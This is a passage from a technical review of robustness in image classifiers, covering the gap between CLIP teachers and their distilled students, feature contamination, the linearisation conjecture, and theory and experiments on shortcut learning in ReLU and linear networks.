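| ImageNet, CLIP-RN101 | 72.33 | 72.28 | 45.27 | 35.18 |
| ImageNet, CLIP-RN50x4 | 76.18 | 76.25 | 51.45 | 41.40 |
| ImageNet, CLIP-RN50x16 | 80.24 | 79.65 | 60.61 | 48.26 |
| ImageNet, CLIP-ViT-B/16 | 79.40 | 73.58 | 57.59 | 37.14 |
| iWildCam, ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 | 49.30 | 32.32 | 32.46 | 13.83 |
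| Camelyon17, CLIP-ViT-B/16 | 98.22 | 98.28 | 92.88 | 89.83 |
| DomainNet, CLIP-RN50 | 87.02 | 77.91 | 82.58 | 64.78 |

RN stands for ResNet and ViT for vision transformer. Figures are accuracies in per cent, except for iWildCam, where they are macro F1 scores. Macro F1 gives rare species the same weight as common ones.

Zhang and colleagues write that the gap is not due to a failure of distillation, because the students' ID performance is similar to their teachers'. This holds for the four ImageNet ResNets, whose ID accuracy is within 0.6 points of the teacher's while their OOD accuracy is 8 to 12 points lower. It also holds for Camelyon17, where the OOD gap is only 3 points, but not for the other three.

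The vision transformer's student is almost 6 points behind its teacher on ID data, which inflates the 20-point OOD gap. The five CLIP teachers lie close to a common curve, which allows a rough correction. Interpolating between CLIP-RN101 and CLIP-RN50x4 suggests that a CLIP teacher with the student's ID accuracy of 73.58% would score about 47% on the OOD sets. The student scores 37%, which leaves a gap of about 10 points, similar to that for the ResNets.

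On iWildCam, the student is 17 points behind on ID data and 19 points behind on OOD data. Nearly all of the OOD gap therefore exists without any shift, so this result is weak evidence about robustness. Unlike the other teachers, this one was a fine-tuned ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, so its student lacked training on ordinary photographs as well as on CLIP's web collection.

DomainNet falls between these cases. From ID data to sketches, the teacher's accuracy drops by 4 points and the student's by 13, so the student is less robust as well as less accurate. But Zhang and colleagues also tried two larger teachers on DomainNet, and the students did worse on both ID and OOD data. They attributed this to the small size of the dataset, which could also have affected the student they did report.

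The four ImageNet ResNets thus provide the best evidence. The students trail their teachers by 0.6 to 1.6 points on ImageNetV2, 5 to 8 on ObjectNet, 9 to 18 on ImageNet-A, 11 to 16 on ImageNet Sketch and 13 to 19 on ImageNet-R. They generalise to new photographs of the familiar kind almost as well as their teachers, and lose most where the style of the image changes. ImageNet-A is a special case because its photographs were chosen for being misclassified by a network trained on ImageNet, and a student that also learned from ImageNet images may make the same mistakes.

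### What matching a teacher on ID data determines

For linear encoders, close imitation on ID data can guarantee close imitation elsewhere. Let the teacher be f_T(x) = Wx and the student f_S(x) = Vx, let ε be the average squared distance on ID data, and let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of E[xxᵀ], which measures how much the ID inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. Then

ε = E‖(W − V)x‖² ≥ λ‖W − V‖²,

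where ‖W − V‖² is the sum of the squared entries. For any input x, from any distribution, the squared distance between the two representations is therefore at most ε‖x‖²/λ. If the imitation is perfect and the ID inputs vary in every direction, the student equals the teacher everywhere. The guarantee weakens as λ falls, and it disappears if some direction is absent from the ID data.

No such guarantee exists for ReLU networks, even if every direction is well covered. Take a teacher whose representation is the core component c itself, and consider a student with the contaminated weights from the two-neuron example, scaled by one half:

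f_S = ½[ReLU(c + b) − ReLU(b − c)].

When the background feature b is at least as large as |c|, both neurons are active, b cancels, and the output is exactly c. If c is ±0.6 and b lies between 0.6 and 1 in training, the student copies the teacher perfectly. At b = −0.7 both neurons are silent, so the student outputs 0 while the teacher still outputs ±0.6. A clean student, ½[ReLU(2c) − ReLU(−2c)], is correct for every b, but its distillation loss is also zero, so the loss can't be used to tell the two students apart.

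The ID data therefore don't determine how the student behaves on other inputs, which is enough to explain a gap on OOD data. Feature contamination is a more specific claim about which student gradient descent finds among the many that match the teacher on ID data. In the regression simulation, a small ReLU network trained to output the core strengths still accumulated background weight, which supports the claim for small networks. For CLIP's students, the accuracy figures are not enough to distinguish contamination from other reasons why training might reach a fragile solution.

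The experiment rules out a poor training objective as the sole cause of OOD failure, at least if "objective" means the property that training rewards on ID images. The students had a target that supports robust classification, and they reproduced it well enough to match ID accuracy. Better imitation can still help. In *Distilling Large Vision-Language Model with Out-of-Distribution Generalizability* (2023), small students recognised unfamiliar object categories substantially better when they imitated the teacher's visual representations more closely and preserved the match between images and text.

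### Spurious correlations inside the target

Zhang and colleagues also argue that spurious correlations cannot explain the gap between student and teacher. They concede that the teacher's representation may contain features that correlate spuriously with the label, but say these features should affect a student that copies the representation as much as they affect the teacher.

This argument covers only correlations between the representation and the label. A student can also rely on spurious features of the image to predict the teacher's representation. Suppose one coordinate of that representation responds to the shape of an elephant, in photographs and drawings alike. In ImageNet photographs, grey wrinkled skin also predicts that coordinate very well. A student that computes the coordinate partly from skin texture will match the teacher on photographs but fail on line drawings.

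Linear theory describes how this can happen even when the teacher uses only core features. Bombari and Mondelli show that ridge regression gives weight to a spurious feature that correlates with the core ones. The distillation runs on ImageNet used weight decay between 0.05 and 0.5, which has a similar though not identical effect to the ridge penalty. Spurious correlation, like contamination, may therefore explain part of the gap.

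### How much of the gap comes from CLIP's training data

Another explanation is that CLIP's training data included the kinds of images that count as OOD for the student. Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed close matches to the test images from the training data and found that CLIP stayed robust. Zhang and colleagues considered the explanation "nullified" by this result.

The same group has since challenged that result. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguished contamination by samples, where the training data contains near-copies of test images, from contamination by domains, where it contains other images in the same style. (Neither is related to feature contamination.) At least 6.4% of the pruned training set, or around 11 million images, still consisted of renditions such as drawings and paintings.

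They labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained classifiers to recognise natural photographs and renditions, and used the classifiers to assemble a set of 57 million natural photographs. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on this set, on a random web sample of equal size, and on a version of the set with 13 million photographs replaced by renditions. The models had the following accuracies on cleaned test sets.

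| Training data (57 million images) | Natural test images | Rendition test images |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| Random web images | 36.99% | 39.58% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |

Removing renditions from the training data did not reduce accuracy on natural images, but it cut accuracy on renditions by more than half. The ratio of this rendition accuracy to that of a model trained on random web images stayed stable from 4 million to 57 million training images, so the authors expect it to hold for larger sets. The model trained on photographs also kept CLIP's usual effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

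ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch together account for 55% to 61% of the total gap between the four ResNet teachers and their distilled students. Exposure to renditions could explain this part of the gap, because the teachers had seen many and the students very few. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that only about 1% of ImageNet's training images are renditions. The rest of the gap comes mostly from ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which contain photographs. Exposure to renditions cannot explain that part, although 57 million web photographs may well cover more viewpoints and settings than ImageNet's 1.3 million.

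Work on fine-tuning suggests the same. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) studied methods that start from CLIP, train further on several source domains and are tested on a new one. They measured each test image's alignment, the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and its correct label before fine-tuning. Accuracy after fine-tuning was almost zero for images with low alignment and close to perfect for those with high alignment. Alignment predicted accuracy much better than whether the pre-training data contained a similar-looking image. Every method performed poorly on low-alignment images, including recent ones that sometimes beat a model trained on the target domain when alignment was high.

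The alignment score partly measures whether CLIP could already classify the image, so some of this relationship is unsurprising. The relationship still shows that fine-tuning on source domains adds little robustness where pre-training had not provided it. It also shows that robustness depends on how well the model learned from the images it saw, and that exposure alone is not enough.

Captions seem to matter less for CLIP's robustness than its training data. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), CLIP models were only slightly more robust than supervised classifiers trained on the same mixtures of image styles, and sometimes no better when a whole style was missing from training. Captions can still influence which features a model represents. *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared CLIP with DINO, which learns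 from images without text, using the same architecture and training data. The two reached similar ImageNet accuracy, but CLIP's representation captured object categories and written text, whereas DINO's responded more to colours and styles.

If the data are decisive, a student should benefit from a wider range of inputs during distillation. *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2023) adds adversarial examples, which are images altered to cause errors, generated using the CLIP teacher. With this method, replacing a CLIP-RN101 teacher with a larger CLIP-ViT-L raised a vision transformer student's accuracy on renditions from 48.7% to 65.1%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 81.2% to 79.6%. The paper suggests that a larger training distribution helps the student learn from such examples. These figures are not comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues,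 because the training differed in several respects, but they indicate that the size of the gap depends on the distillation method.

### Evidence of contamination in the students

Since accuracy alone cannot identify the cause, Zhang and colleagues looked inside the networks. They measured neuron selectivity, which compares a neuron's mean activation for its preferred class, μ_max, with its mean over all classes, μ:

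selectivity = (μ_max − μ) / (|μ_max| + |μ| + a tiny constant).

A neuron's selectivity is 0 if it responds equally to every class and almost 1 if it responds to only one class out of a thousand. The distilled CLIP-RN50 and CLIP-ViT-B/16 students were much more selective than networks with random weights, and their selectivity dropped on OOD images.

Like activation asymmetry, the rise during training is only weak evidence of contamination. Comparing the students with their robust teachers would be more informative, because if CLIP's own neurons are just as selective, selectivity cannot explain why the students are fragile.

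The drop in selectivity on OOD images does not fit the theory neatly. In the theory, shifted background features lower a neuron's pre-activation for every class, which can raise selectivity. For example, a ReLU neuron with a mean activation of 1 for its preferred class and 0.3 overall has a selectivity of 0.54. If the shift lowers both means by 0.2, selectivity rises to 0.78. It falls only if the neuron goes silent altogether or starts to respond to other classes. Either could happen in a deep network, but the drop could also have a simpler cause, which is that the core features are harder to detect in a sketch.

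Prediction heatmaps provide a second kind of evidence. They use the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to the network's feature maps to show which parts of an image raise that score. On DomainNet, the student's heatmaps centred on the object in ID images and became weaker there in OOD images. Zhang and colleagues also controlled the shift by varying the strength of style transfer, which repaints a photograph in another style while preserving its layout. The heatmaps weakened in a similar way.

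Coupling between core and background features in the same neuron would produce this pattern. But style transfer changes the look of the object as well as its surroundings, so a student that recognised elephants by their skin would lose the same part of its heatmap without any coupling. Changing only the surroundings would better distinguish the two explanations.

The brick-red padding in the CIFAR-10 experiment leaves the object intact, and a linear map could recover the original picture and discard the border. The colour difference between the learned filters is therefore better evidence than the heatmaps. Zhang and colleagues found no clear geometric patterns in the red areas, which they attribute to random cropping and flipping during training. The comparison with their theory is limited because they trained the visualised networks on adversarially altered images, which can itself change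 what the filters look like. The padding was also always the same colour, so it acted more like a bias than a background feature that varies from image to image. Padding of random colours would match the theory more closely and allow a test with new colours.

### The linearisation conjecture

Zhang and colleagues propose an explanation of why CLIP escapes the problem. They conjecture that pre-training on sufficiently diverse data does not remove background features but linearises them in the representation. The vector for an image with class c and background b would then be approximately a sum,

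z = u_c + v_b,

with one part for the class and another for the background. A linear probe with weights w outputs w·u_c + w·v_b. Changing the background from b to b′ shifts the output by w·(v_b′ − v_b), whatever the class. The additive rule of linear models holds again, this time for the representation instead of the input. A background change can still cause errors if the probe gives it weight, but it can no longer switch off the neurons that carry the class, and refitting the probe could correct it.

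Their evidence comes from PACS, a dataset with seven categories in four styles. They fitted linear probes on photographs, art paintings and cartoons, and kept sketches as the OOD data. They compared CLIP with a ResNet-50 trained by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training to minimise average loss. They also trained linear classifiers to identify an image's style from its representation.

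| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Error in identifying the style |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViT-B/16 | 99.68% | 91.59% | 0.06% |
| CLIP-RN50 | 97.35% | 85.67% | 0.19% |
| ERM ResNet-50 | 99.28% | 76.47% | 1.02% |

CLIP's representations clearly retain the style, which supports the first half of the conjecture, that robust models need not discard background features. The second half is harder to support with these numbers, because style is also linearly separable in the fragile ERM model, where a linear classifier identifies it with almost 99% accuracy.

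Linear separability is also a weaker condition than the sum in the conjecture. For example, photographs of cats and dogs could sit at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and sketches of cats and dogs at (−1, 5) and (1, 5). The second coordinate separates the two styles perfectly. But a probe trained on the photographs uses the first coordinate and gets every sketch wrong, because the difference between cats and dogs points the opposite way in sketches. The sum would require that difference to have the same direction in both styles.

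Many more neurons were active in the first block of CLIP-RN50 than in its student, even on ImageNet images where the two had nearly equal accuracy. Zhang and colleagues reason that if different features activate different neurons, more neurons should be active for each image. Richer features would also activate more neurons, whether or not the features are coupled.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) later tested the sum directly in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* They trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on images with two labelled attributes, such as colour and shape, withheld some combinations, and measured the share of variance in the representations (R²) explained by a sum of one vector per attribute. Training on up to four times as many images of the same combinations hardly helped, and accuracy remained 60 to 80 points lower on unseen combinations than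 on seen ones. Adding new combinations did help. Once training included about a quarter of all combinations, linear probes fitted to a balanced sample could recover both attributes perfectly, but the networks' own accuracy on unseen combinations was still only 60% to 80% when training covered a moderate share of combinations. When it covered more than three quarters, R² exceeded 0.8 and accuracy exceeded 90% on most datasets.

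These results support the conjecture's claim that diverse data, rather than more data, produce a linear structure. They also confirm that a background feature can be read off without that structure, which is the weakness of the PACS test.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, give a theoretical reason to expect it. They consider attributes with two values each and linear probes trained by gradient descent on a logistic loss. They prove that if a probe trained on any permitted subset of attribute combinations classifies all combinations correctly, and its predicted probabilities do not depend on the subset, then the representation must be a sum of one vector per attribute, with orthogonal directions for different attributes. Under the same conditions, such a representation is also sufficient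 for this generalisation. Orthogonality matters for background shifts because a probe that uses only the class direction then has w·(v_b′ − v_b) = 0.

Requiring that the probabilities never change is strict, and real models only partly meet the resulting conditions. Across CLIP, SigLIP (a relative of CLIP with a different loss) and DINO, the sum explained 40% to 60% of the variance (R²), against 12% to 42% for a random baseline. The average similarity between directions for different attributes was about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Higher R² correlated with better accuracy on unseen combinations, but the models also differed in many other ways. DINO shows the pattern even though it was trained without captions.

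The conjecture has better support now than in 2024, but pre-trained models linearise background features only partially. It also concerns the encoder's output, whereas contamination occurs in the pre-activations of hidden neurons. Measuring R² in each layer of a CLIP-RN50 teacher and its distilled student would connect the two. If contamination explains the gap between teacher and student, the student's hidden layers should have lower R² than the teacher's, even on data that both models classify equally well.

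## Preferring a stronger signal to a more reliable one

A spurious feature predicts the label in training, unlike the background features in feature contamination. A linear model gives it a weight that depends on its correlations with the label and with the other features. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) found that non-linear networks rely on such a feature more than these correlations warrant if it is strongly present in the input. A network can even rely more on a strong feature than on a weaker one that predicts the label more reliably.

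### Predictivity and availability

Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label in training. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. It covers any factor that makes the model use a feature more than a purely statistical account would predict. Texture seems to be highly available to image classifiers. Networks trained on ImageNet classify mostly by texture, so they may mistake a wrinkled, hairless cat for an elephant.

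To vary the two properties separately, Hermann and colleagues generated data from a shortcut feature z_s and a core feature z_c. Given a label y of +1 or −1,

z_s = y μ_s + n_s and z_c = y μ_c + n_c,

where the noise terms are standard normal and have a correlation of 0.6. The sign of a feature matches the label with probability Φ(μ), which is its predictivity. A mean of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9, and a mean of 1.04 gives 0.85.

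The model receives a vector with 100 dimensions,

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. The factors α_s and α_c are the amplifications, and their ratio sets how available the shortcut is relative to the core feature. Amplification multiplies a feature's signal and noise alike, so it leaves predictivity unchanged. (Hermann and colleagues also varied availability by hiding the core feature behind non-linear transformations.)

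### Shortcut bias

As in the least-squares example, using the shortcut is not in itself a mistake. The optimal classifier for these data is linear, with weights proportional to μ_s − 0.6μ_c for the shortcut and μ_c − 0.6μ_s for the core feature. If both predictivities are 0.9, the weights are equal. If the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85 and the core feature's stays at 0.9, the weights are 0.27 for the shortcut and 0.66 for the core feature. If the shortcut's predictivity is below about 0.78, its weight is negative and the optimal classifier uses it as a suppressor.

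Hermann and colleagues therefore measured reliance on the shortcut relative to the optimal classifier. They recorded a model's decisions ŷ, coded as 0 or 1, on a grid of n = 900 points that covers the values of both features evenly, and computed

reliance = (2/n) ( |Σ ŷ sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ sign(z_c)| ).

A model's reliance is 1 if it uses only the shortcut, −1 if it uses only the core feature, and 0 if it uses both equally. Shortcut bias is the model's reliance minus that of the optimal classifier.

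A model with a positive bias uses the shortcut more than the optimal classifier does, but it may still use the core feature more than the shortcut. When the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85, the optimal classifier's reliance is about −0.67, so a network relies mainly on the shortcut only if its bias exceeds about 0.67. When the two features are equally predictive, the optimal reliance is 0, so a network with any positive bias relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature.

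### Linear, ReLU and tanh networks

Each training set had 3,200 examples with balanced classes, and the results are averages over ten runs. The first experiment trained ReLU networks of depth 8 and width 128 on data with various amplification ratios and shortcut predictivities, keeping the core feature's predictivity at 0.9. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the amplification ratio was high enough, they relied more on the shortcut even though it was less predictive. The effect persisted when the noise correlation was changed to 0.4 or 0.8.

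To isolate the role of the activation function, Hermann and colleagues compared linear, ReLU and tanh networks with the same data and initial weights. The networks had depth 2 and width 128, both predictivities were 0.9, and the amplification ratio was 32. The ReLU and tanh networks had a larger shortcut bias than the linear ones. Networks with a single hidden layer showed the same difference over a range of ratios and predictivities. Tanh networks should largely escape feature contamination in the simplest task of Zhang and colleagues, so shortcut bias probably does not depend on the same mechanism.

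With an amplification ratio of 64 and a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, deeper ReLU networks had a larger bias towards the shortcut than shallower ones trained on the same data.

Hermann and colleagues computed their benchmark, the optimal classifier, by linear discriminant analysis, which for two classes gives the same decision boundary as least squares. Their networks also minimised squared error, so a linear network trained to convergence must match the benchmark. This makes the linear result less surprising. The comparison is still informative, because a ReLU network can represent the same classifier (ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u), but training produced a different one.

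One possible reason is that nearly all the ReLU gates open and close with the shortcut at the start of training. With a ratio of 32 and two features of equal size, the shortcut contributes more than the core feature to the pre-activation of about 98% of neurons with random weights. The network's output can then be strongly non-linear in the shortcut, but it is almost linear in the core feature. This explanation is speculative, and measuring the gates during training would test it.

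### When amplification affects a linear model

The two-feature example from the first section shows why amplification need not affect a linear model. Least squares gave the core feature c and the background feature b a weight of 1/3 each. If we multiply b by 10, least squares divides b's weight by 10, and the output stays the same.

Regularisation breaks this invariance. A ridge penalty of λ = 1 gives both features a weight of 0.25 if they have the same scale. Multiplying b by 10 raises its weight per original unit to 0.40 and lowers the weight of c to 0.20. A small weight on the amplified feature has a large effect, so the penalty barely reduces its contribution. Bombari and Mondelli proved a bound on the spurious correlation learned by ridge regression, which likewise increases with the largest eigenvalue of the spurious feature's covariance, meaning its variance in the direction where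 it varies most.

Stopping training early has a similar effect. In the amplified example, gradient descent from zero adjusts the contribution of b 100 times faster than that of the core feature c. The weight of b, per original unit, first rises to about 1/2 while the weight of c stays near zero. Both weights then move slowly towards 1/3. If training stops between these two phases, the linear model relies almost entirely on the amplified feature.

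Amplifying a signal makes no difference to a linear model only if the model is trained to convergence without a penalty on its weights. Hermann and colleagues describe their linear models as "relatively unbiased", and incomplete convergence could explain some of the remaining bias.

### Object size and image backgrounds

A feature that covers more pixels in an image has a larger amplification. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square at random positions in each image, with the circle's colour set by the shortcut feature and the square's by the core feature. When the two features were equally predictive, a ResNet-18 relied more on the circle as its area grew from one to five times that of the square. At four times the square's area, the network had a shortcut bias even when the circle was less predictive than the square.

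This experiment shows the effect of size, but it does not show whether non-linearity causes that effect, because it did not include a linear network. The result fits the observation that classifiers often use the background of a photograph, which usually covers more pixels than the object.

The test on natural images used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The bird's predictivity stayed at 0.99 while the background's varied. As the background became more predictive, a ResNet-18 gained accuracy when bird and background agreed and lost a great deal when they disagreed. The optimal classifier was much less sensitive to this change. Results were similar for CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where the network learned to predict the label "attractive" and the other feature was whether the person was smiling.

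A network trained from scratch on only 1,200 bird images may not recognise the birds well, though. Suppose it identifies the type of bird 80% of the time and the background every time. If the background's predictivity exceeds 0.8, the network should then follow the background whenever the two conflict. It would look biased compared with an optimal classifier that is given the features' true values, even though it would be making good use of the information it can extract. Hermann and colleagues would count the difficulty of recognising the birds as low availability, but this case differs from the preference in the synthetic data, where a linear model can recover both features exactly.

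They also altered the images directly. Accuracy on birds with conflicting backgrounds improved when they enlarged the bird, removed parts of the background, converted the background to greyscale, added noise to it or filtered out its fine detail. Maps of the image regions that influenced the decision supported this interpretation, showing that networks trained on small birds mainly used the background, whereas those trained on large birds used the bird. Some of these changes, such as greyscale conversion and noise, also destroy information. They therefore reduce the background's predictivity as well as its availability, which makes them a less clean test than amplification.

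These changes also affected a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, in which only the final linear layer was trainable. That model is linear in its trainable weights, so a non-linear training process cannot explain its sensitivity to the changes. The fixed non-linear layers had already determined how strongly bird and background appeared in the representation. Pre-training reduced the problem, perhaps because the network had learned to ignore some variations in the background.

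### The kernel argument

Hermann and colleagues also gave a theoretical explanation, based on the kernel that describes a very wide network with two layers. For a kernel k, they consider the operation that turns a function f into

(Tf)(x) = E[ k(x, x′) f(x′) ],

where the average is over training inputs x′. An eigenfunction is a function that T merely multiplies by a constant, and the constant is its eigenvalue. The trained model's prediction is a weighted sum of the eigenfunctions with non-zero eigenvalues.

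The two feature directions are nearly orthogonal, so one can treat the input as having two coordinates, α_s z_s and α_c z_c. Let M = (α_s μ_s, α_c μ_c) be the mean of the positive class. The proof assumes that the variation within each class is very small, which places all positive examples at M and all negative ones at −M. Then

(Tf)(x) = ½ k(x, M) f(M) + ½ k(x, −M) f(−M),

so there are at most two eigenfunctions with non-zero eigenvalues.

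For a linear network the kernel is the inner product x·x′. The two terms k(x, M) and k(x, −M) differ only in sign, which leaves one eigenfunction, x·M/‖M‖². For a ReLU network the kernel is

k(x, x′) = ‖x‖ ‖x′‖ h(u), with h(u) = [ u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²) ] / π,

where u is the cosine of the angle between x and x′. The proof replaces h(u) with the polynomial 0.265(1 + u)². The ReLU kernel then has the linear eigenfunction and a second one, ‖x‖(1 + v²)/(2‖M‖), where v is the cosine of the angle between x and M. This second function takes the same value at x and −x, which no linear function except zero can do.

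Hermann and colleagues test for bias by slightly rescaling one feature, which changes the vector M to M′, and computing the similarity γ between the old and new prediction functions. They define the model's sensitivity to a feature as a derivative of γ with respect to that feature's scale, using the lowest-order derivative that differs between the two features.

For the linear kernel, rescaling multiplies the single eigenfunction by a constant. The similarity measure ignores such constants, so γ remains 1 and every derivative is zero. For the ReLU kernel, rescaling changes the proportions of the two eigenfunctions. Working through the definitions gives

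γ = 1 / √(1 + tan⁸(δ/2)),

where δ is the angle between M and M′. For small angles, γ is about 1 − δ⁸/512. The first seven derivatives are therefore zero, the eighth is the same for both features, and a difference first appears in the ninth. Let q_s and q_c be the shares of ‖M‖² that come from the shortcut and the core feature. The difference between the sensitivities is

5670 q_s⁴ q_c⁴ (q_s − q_c).

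The bias towards the shortcut is positive if α_s μ_s exceeds α_c μ_c. When the two features are equally predictive, the model is therefore always biased towards the more amplified one. If the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.9, the model favours the shortcut once its amplification is at least 1.24 times that of the core feature.

### How far the theorem explains the experiments

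The formula gives a clear rule for trading predictivity against availability, but the effect behind it is tiny. Doubling one of two equal features rotates M by 18 degrees, which lowers γ by less than one part in a million. With equal predictivities, the difference in sensitivity peaks at 4.6, at an amplification ratio of about 1.4, and falls to about 5 × 10⁻⁹ at a ratio of 32. But in the experiments, only high ratios made networks prefer the less predictive feature. Hermann and colleagues use only the sign of the difference, and its size is not a reliable estimate of the bias.

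The polynomial approximation is 6% too high for two inputs in the same direction and 17% too low for two inputs at right angles. The kernel h also describes a network that trains only its output weights, and training the hidden weights as well adds the term u(π − arccos u)/π. Correcting for both would preserve the two-eigenfunction structure but might change the exact rule.

A more serious difficulty is that sensitivity is not the same as shortcut bias. In the proof, the linear model's output is proportional to x·M. Expressed in the original features, this is

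α_s² μ_s z_s + α_c² μ_c z_c.

With equal predictivities and a ratio of 32, the shortcut has 1,024 times the weight of the core feature. This linear model's reliance score would be almost 1, while the optimal score is 0, so the supposedly unbiased model has a very large shortcut bias by the definition used in the experiments.

This discrepancy comes from the assumption that examples vary little within each class. If all positive examples are at M, many weightings fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent from zero converges to the one that points towards M. In the experiments, the examples are spread widely around their class means, so a poor weighting increases the squared error, and training moves a linear network towards the optimal classifier. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem for the claim that converged linear networks are unaffected by amplification.

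### Shortcut learning in linear networks

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, used the same kind of kernel analysis and found shortcut learning in linear networks. They model the data as clusters, where cluster k contains a share π_k of the examples, is centred at μ_k and has variance σ_k² in every direction. Most examples belong to clusters in which the spurious feature agrees with the label.

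They define a feature as an eigenfunction of the NTK. For a linear network, each eigenfunction is proportional to x·v for some direction v, and its eigenvalue is

λ = Σ π_k σ_k² + a,

where a is the eigenvalue of the matrix Σ π_k μ_k μ_kᵀ for that direction. During training, the error along an eigenfunction shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt). If the cluster centres are about equally far from the origin, directions that point towards large clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut first.

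The shortcut also has more influence after convergence. Suppose that two clusters lie at opposite ends of a horizontal axis, one for each class, and together contain a share π of the examples. Two smaller clusters lie on a vertical axis. All four centres are at distance m from the origin and have variance σ². Squared-error training then gives the horizontal direction the weight

π m / (σ² + π m²),

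and the vertical weight has the same form with 1 − π in place of π. The table shows the weights for m = 4 when the horizontal clusters contain 95% of the examples.

| Standard deviation σ | Horizontal (majority) weight | Vertical (minority) weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.247 |
| 1 | 0.235 | 0.111 |

With σ = 1, the model classifies 95.7% of the minority examples correctly, compared with 99.8% if the two weights were equal. With σ = 0.1, the imbalance has almost no effect. Lim and colleagues point out that Hermann and colleagues would therefore miss this form of shortcut learning, because they assume a small variance. In simulations by Lim and colleagues, the decision boundary of a two-layer ReLU network tilted towards the larger clusters only when the variance was large, as the linear formula predicts.

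Lim and colleagues also examined the max-margin solution, which Puli and colleagues had identified as a main cause of shortcut learning. One proposed remedy adds a penalty on large outputs to the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification. Lim and colleagues proved that as this penalty grows, the ratios between a linear network's weights approach those of squared-error training. Squared-error training still favours the majority clusters, so controlling the margin cannot by itself remove the shortcut.

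Their evidence from larger networks is weaker. They inspected the test predictions of a pretrained ResNet-18 and constructed a "shortcut label" that resembled them. For Waterbirds, this label was positive only for water birds on water. They then measured availability as the alignment between a labelling g and the network's kernel matrix K,

A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖),

which is high when g lies mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. The shortcut label had higher availability than the true label on average, but the difference on Waterbirds with cross-entropy training was 0.015, with a spread of 0.045 over five runs. On test data, the predictions matched the shortcut label 83% of the time and the true label 82% of the time. Since Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut label for its resemblance to the predictions, even this small advantage is unsurprising.

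The measure also failed in one test. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on images with the birds reduced in size by 40% made predictions that matched the background more closely than the true label, even though the background had the lower availability. Most of the birds were land birds, so the network first learned to call every bird a land bird, and this early shortcut distorted the comparison.

### Whether the two results conflict

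The two papers use similar words for different quantities.

| | Hermann and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Latent variable that generates the input | Eigenfunction of the NTK |
| Source of the shortcut's advantage | Larger amplitude | Larger number of examples |
| Availability | Amplification set by the experimenter | Alignment of a labelling with the network's kernel |
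| Variation within classes or clusters | Small in the theorems, large in the experiments | Essential to the result after convergence |
| Comparison for a trained model | Optimal classifier | Influence of other features |
| Finding for linear networks | No sensitivity to amplification | Faster learning and greater influence of majority features |

The results are compatible. The share of examples in the majority clusters corresponds roughly to predictivity, since the shortcut agrees with the label on those examples. Hermann and colleagues expect a good classifier to give a more predictive feature more weight, and they subtract that weight when they calculate bias. Lim and colleagues count the same weight as shortcut learning because it harms the minority group. Their converged linear network is the least-squares solution, so it would have no shortcut bias against a linear discriminant analysis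 benchmark.

The two accounts appear to disagree more about signal strength. Lim and colleagues note that moving a cluster's centre further from the origin increases the eigenvalue but tends to reduce the final weight. But that weight multiplies a larger input, so the contribution at the cluster's centre, πm²/(σ² + πm²), still grows with the distance m. Their model keeps the noise fixed, so a larger m makes the feature more reliable as well as stronger, whereas amplifying a feature in the experiments of Hermann and colleagues does not make it more reliable.

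The eigenvalue formula also explains the effect of early stopping, because amplifying a feature raises the eigenvalue of its direction. ReLU and tanh networks have an additional preference that a linear model with the same data and initial weights largely lacks.

Availability also depends on the network's initial weights. Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish cats from dogs in images where most cats were dark and most dogs were light. When the network was trained from scratch, colour was more available than the true label, and the network relied on colour. After pre-training on ImageNet, which includes many cats and dogs, the true label was more available, and the network relied mainly on the animals' appearance.

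## A linear shortcut beside a non-linear rule

In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, a linear model could recover both the core feature and the shortcut from the input. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a task where only the shortcut is linear, so it is the only feature a linear model can use. They prove that SGD can train a small ReLU network to follow the shortcut on almost every example, even though such a network can compute the correct rule exactly.

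### The data and the linear model

Each input x consists of d bits, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two bits, y = −x₁x₂, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are equal. The third bit is the shortcut, which equals y with probability 1 − λ and −y otherwise, so λ is the share of the minority group, where the shortcut disagrees with the label. The other d − 3 bits are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. All bits have the same magnitude, so the shortcut is not amplified relative to the others.

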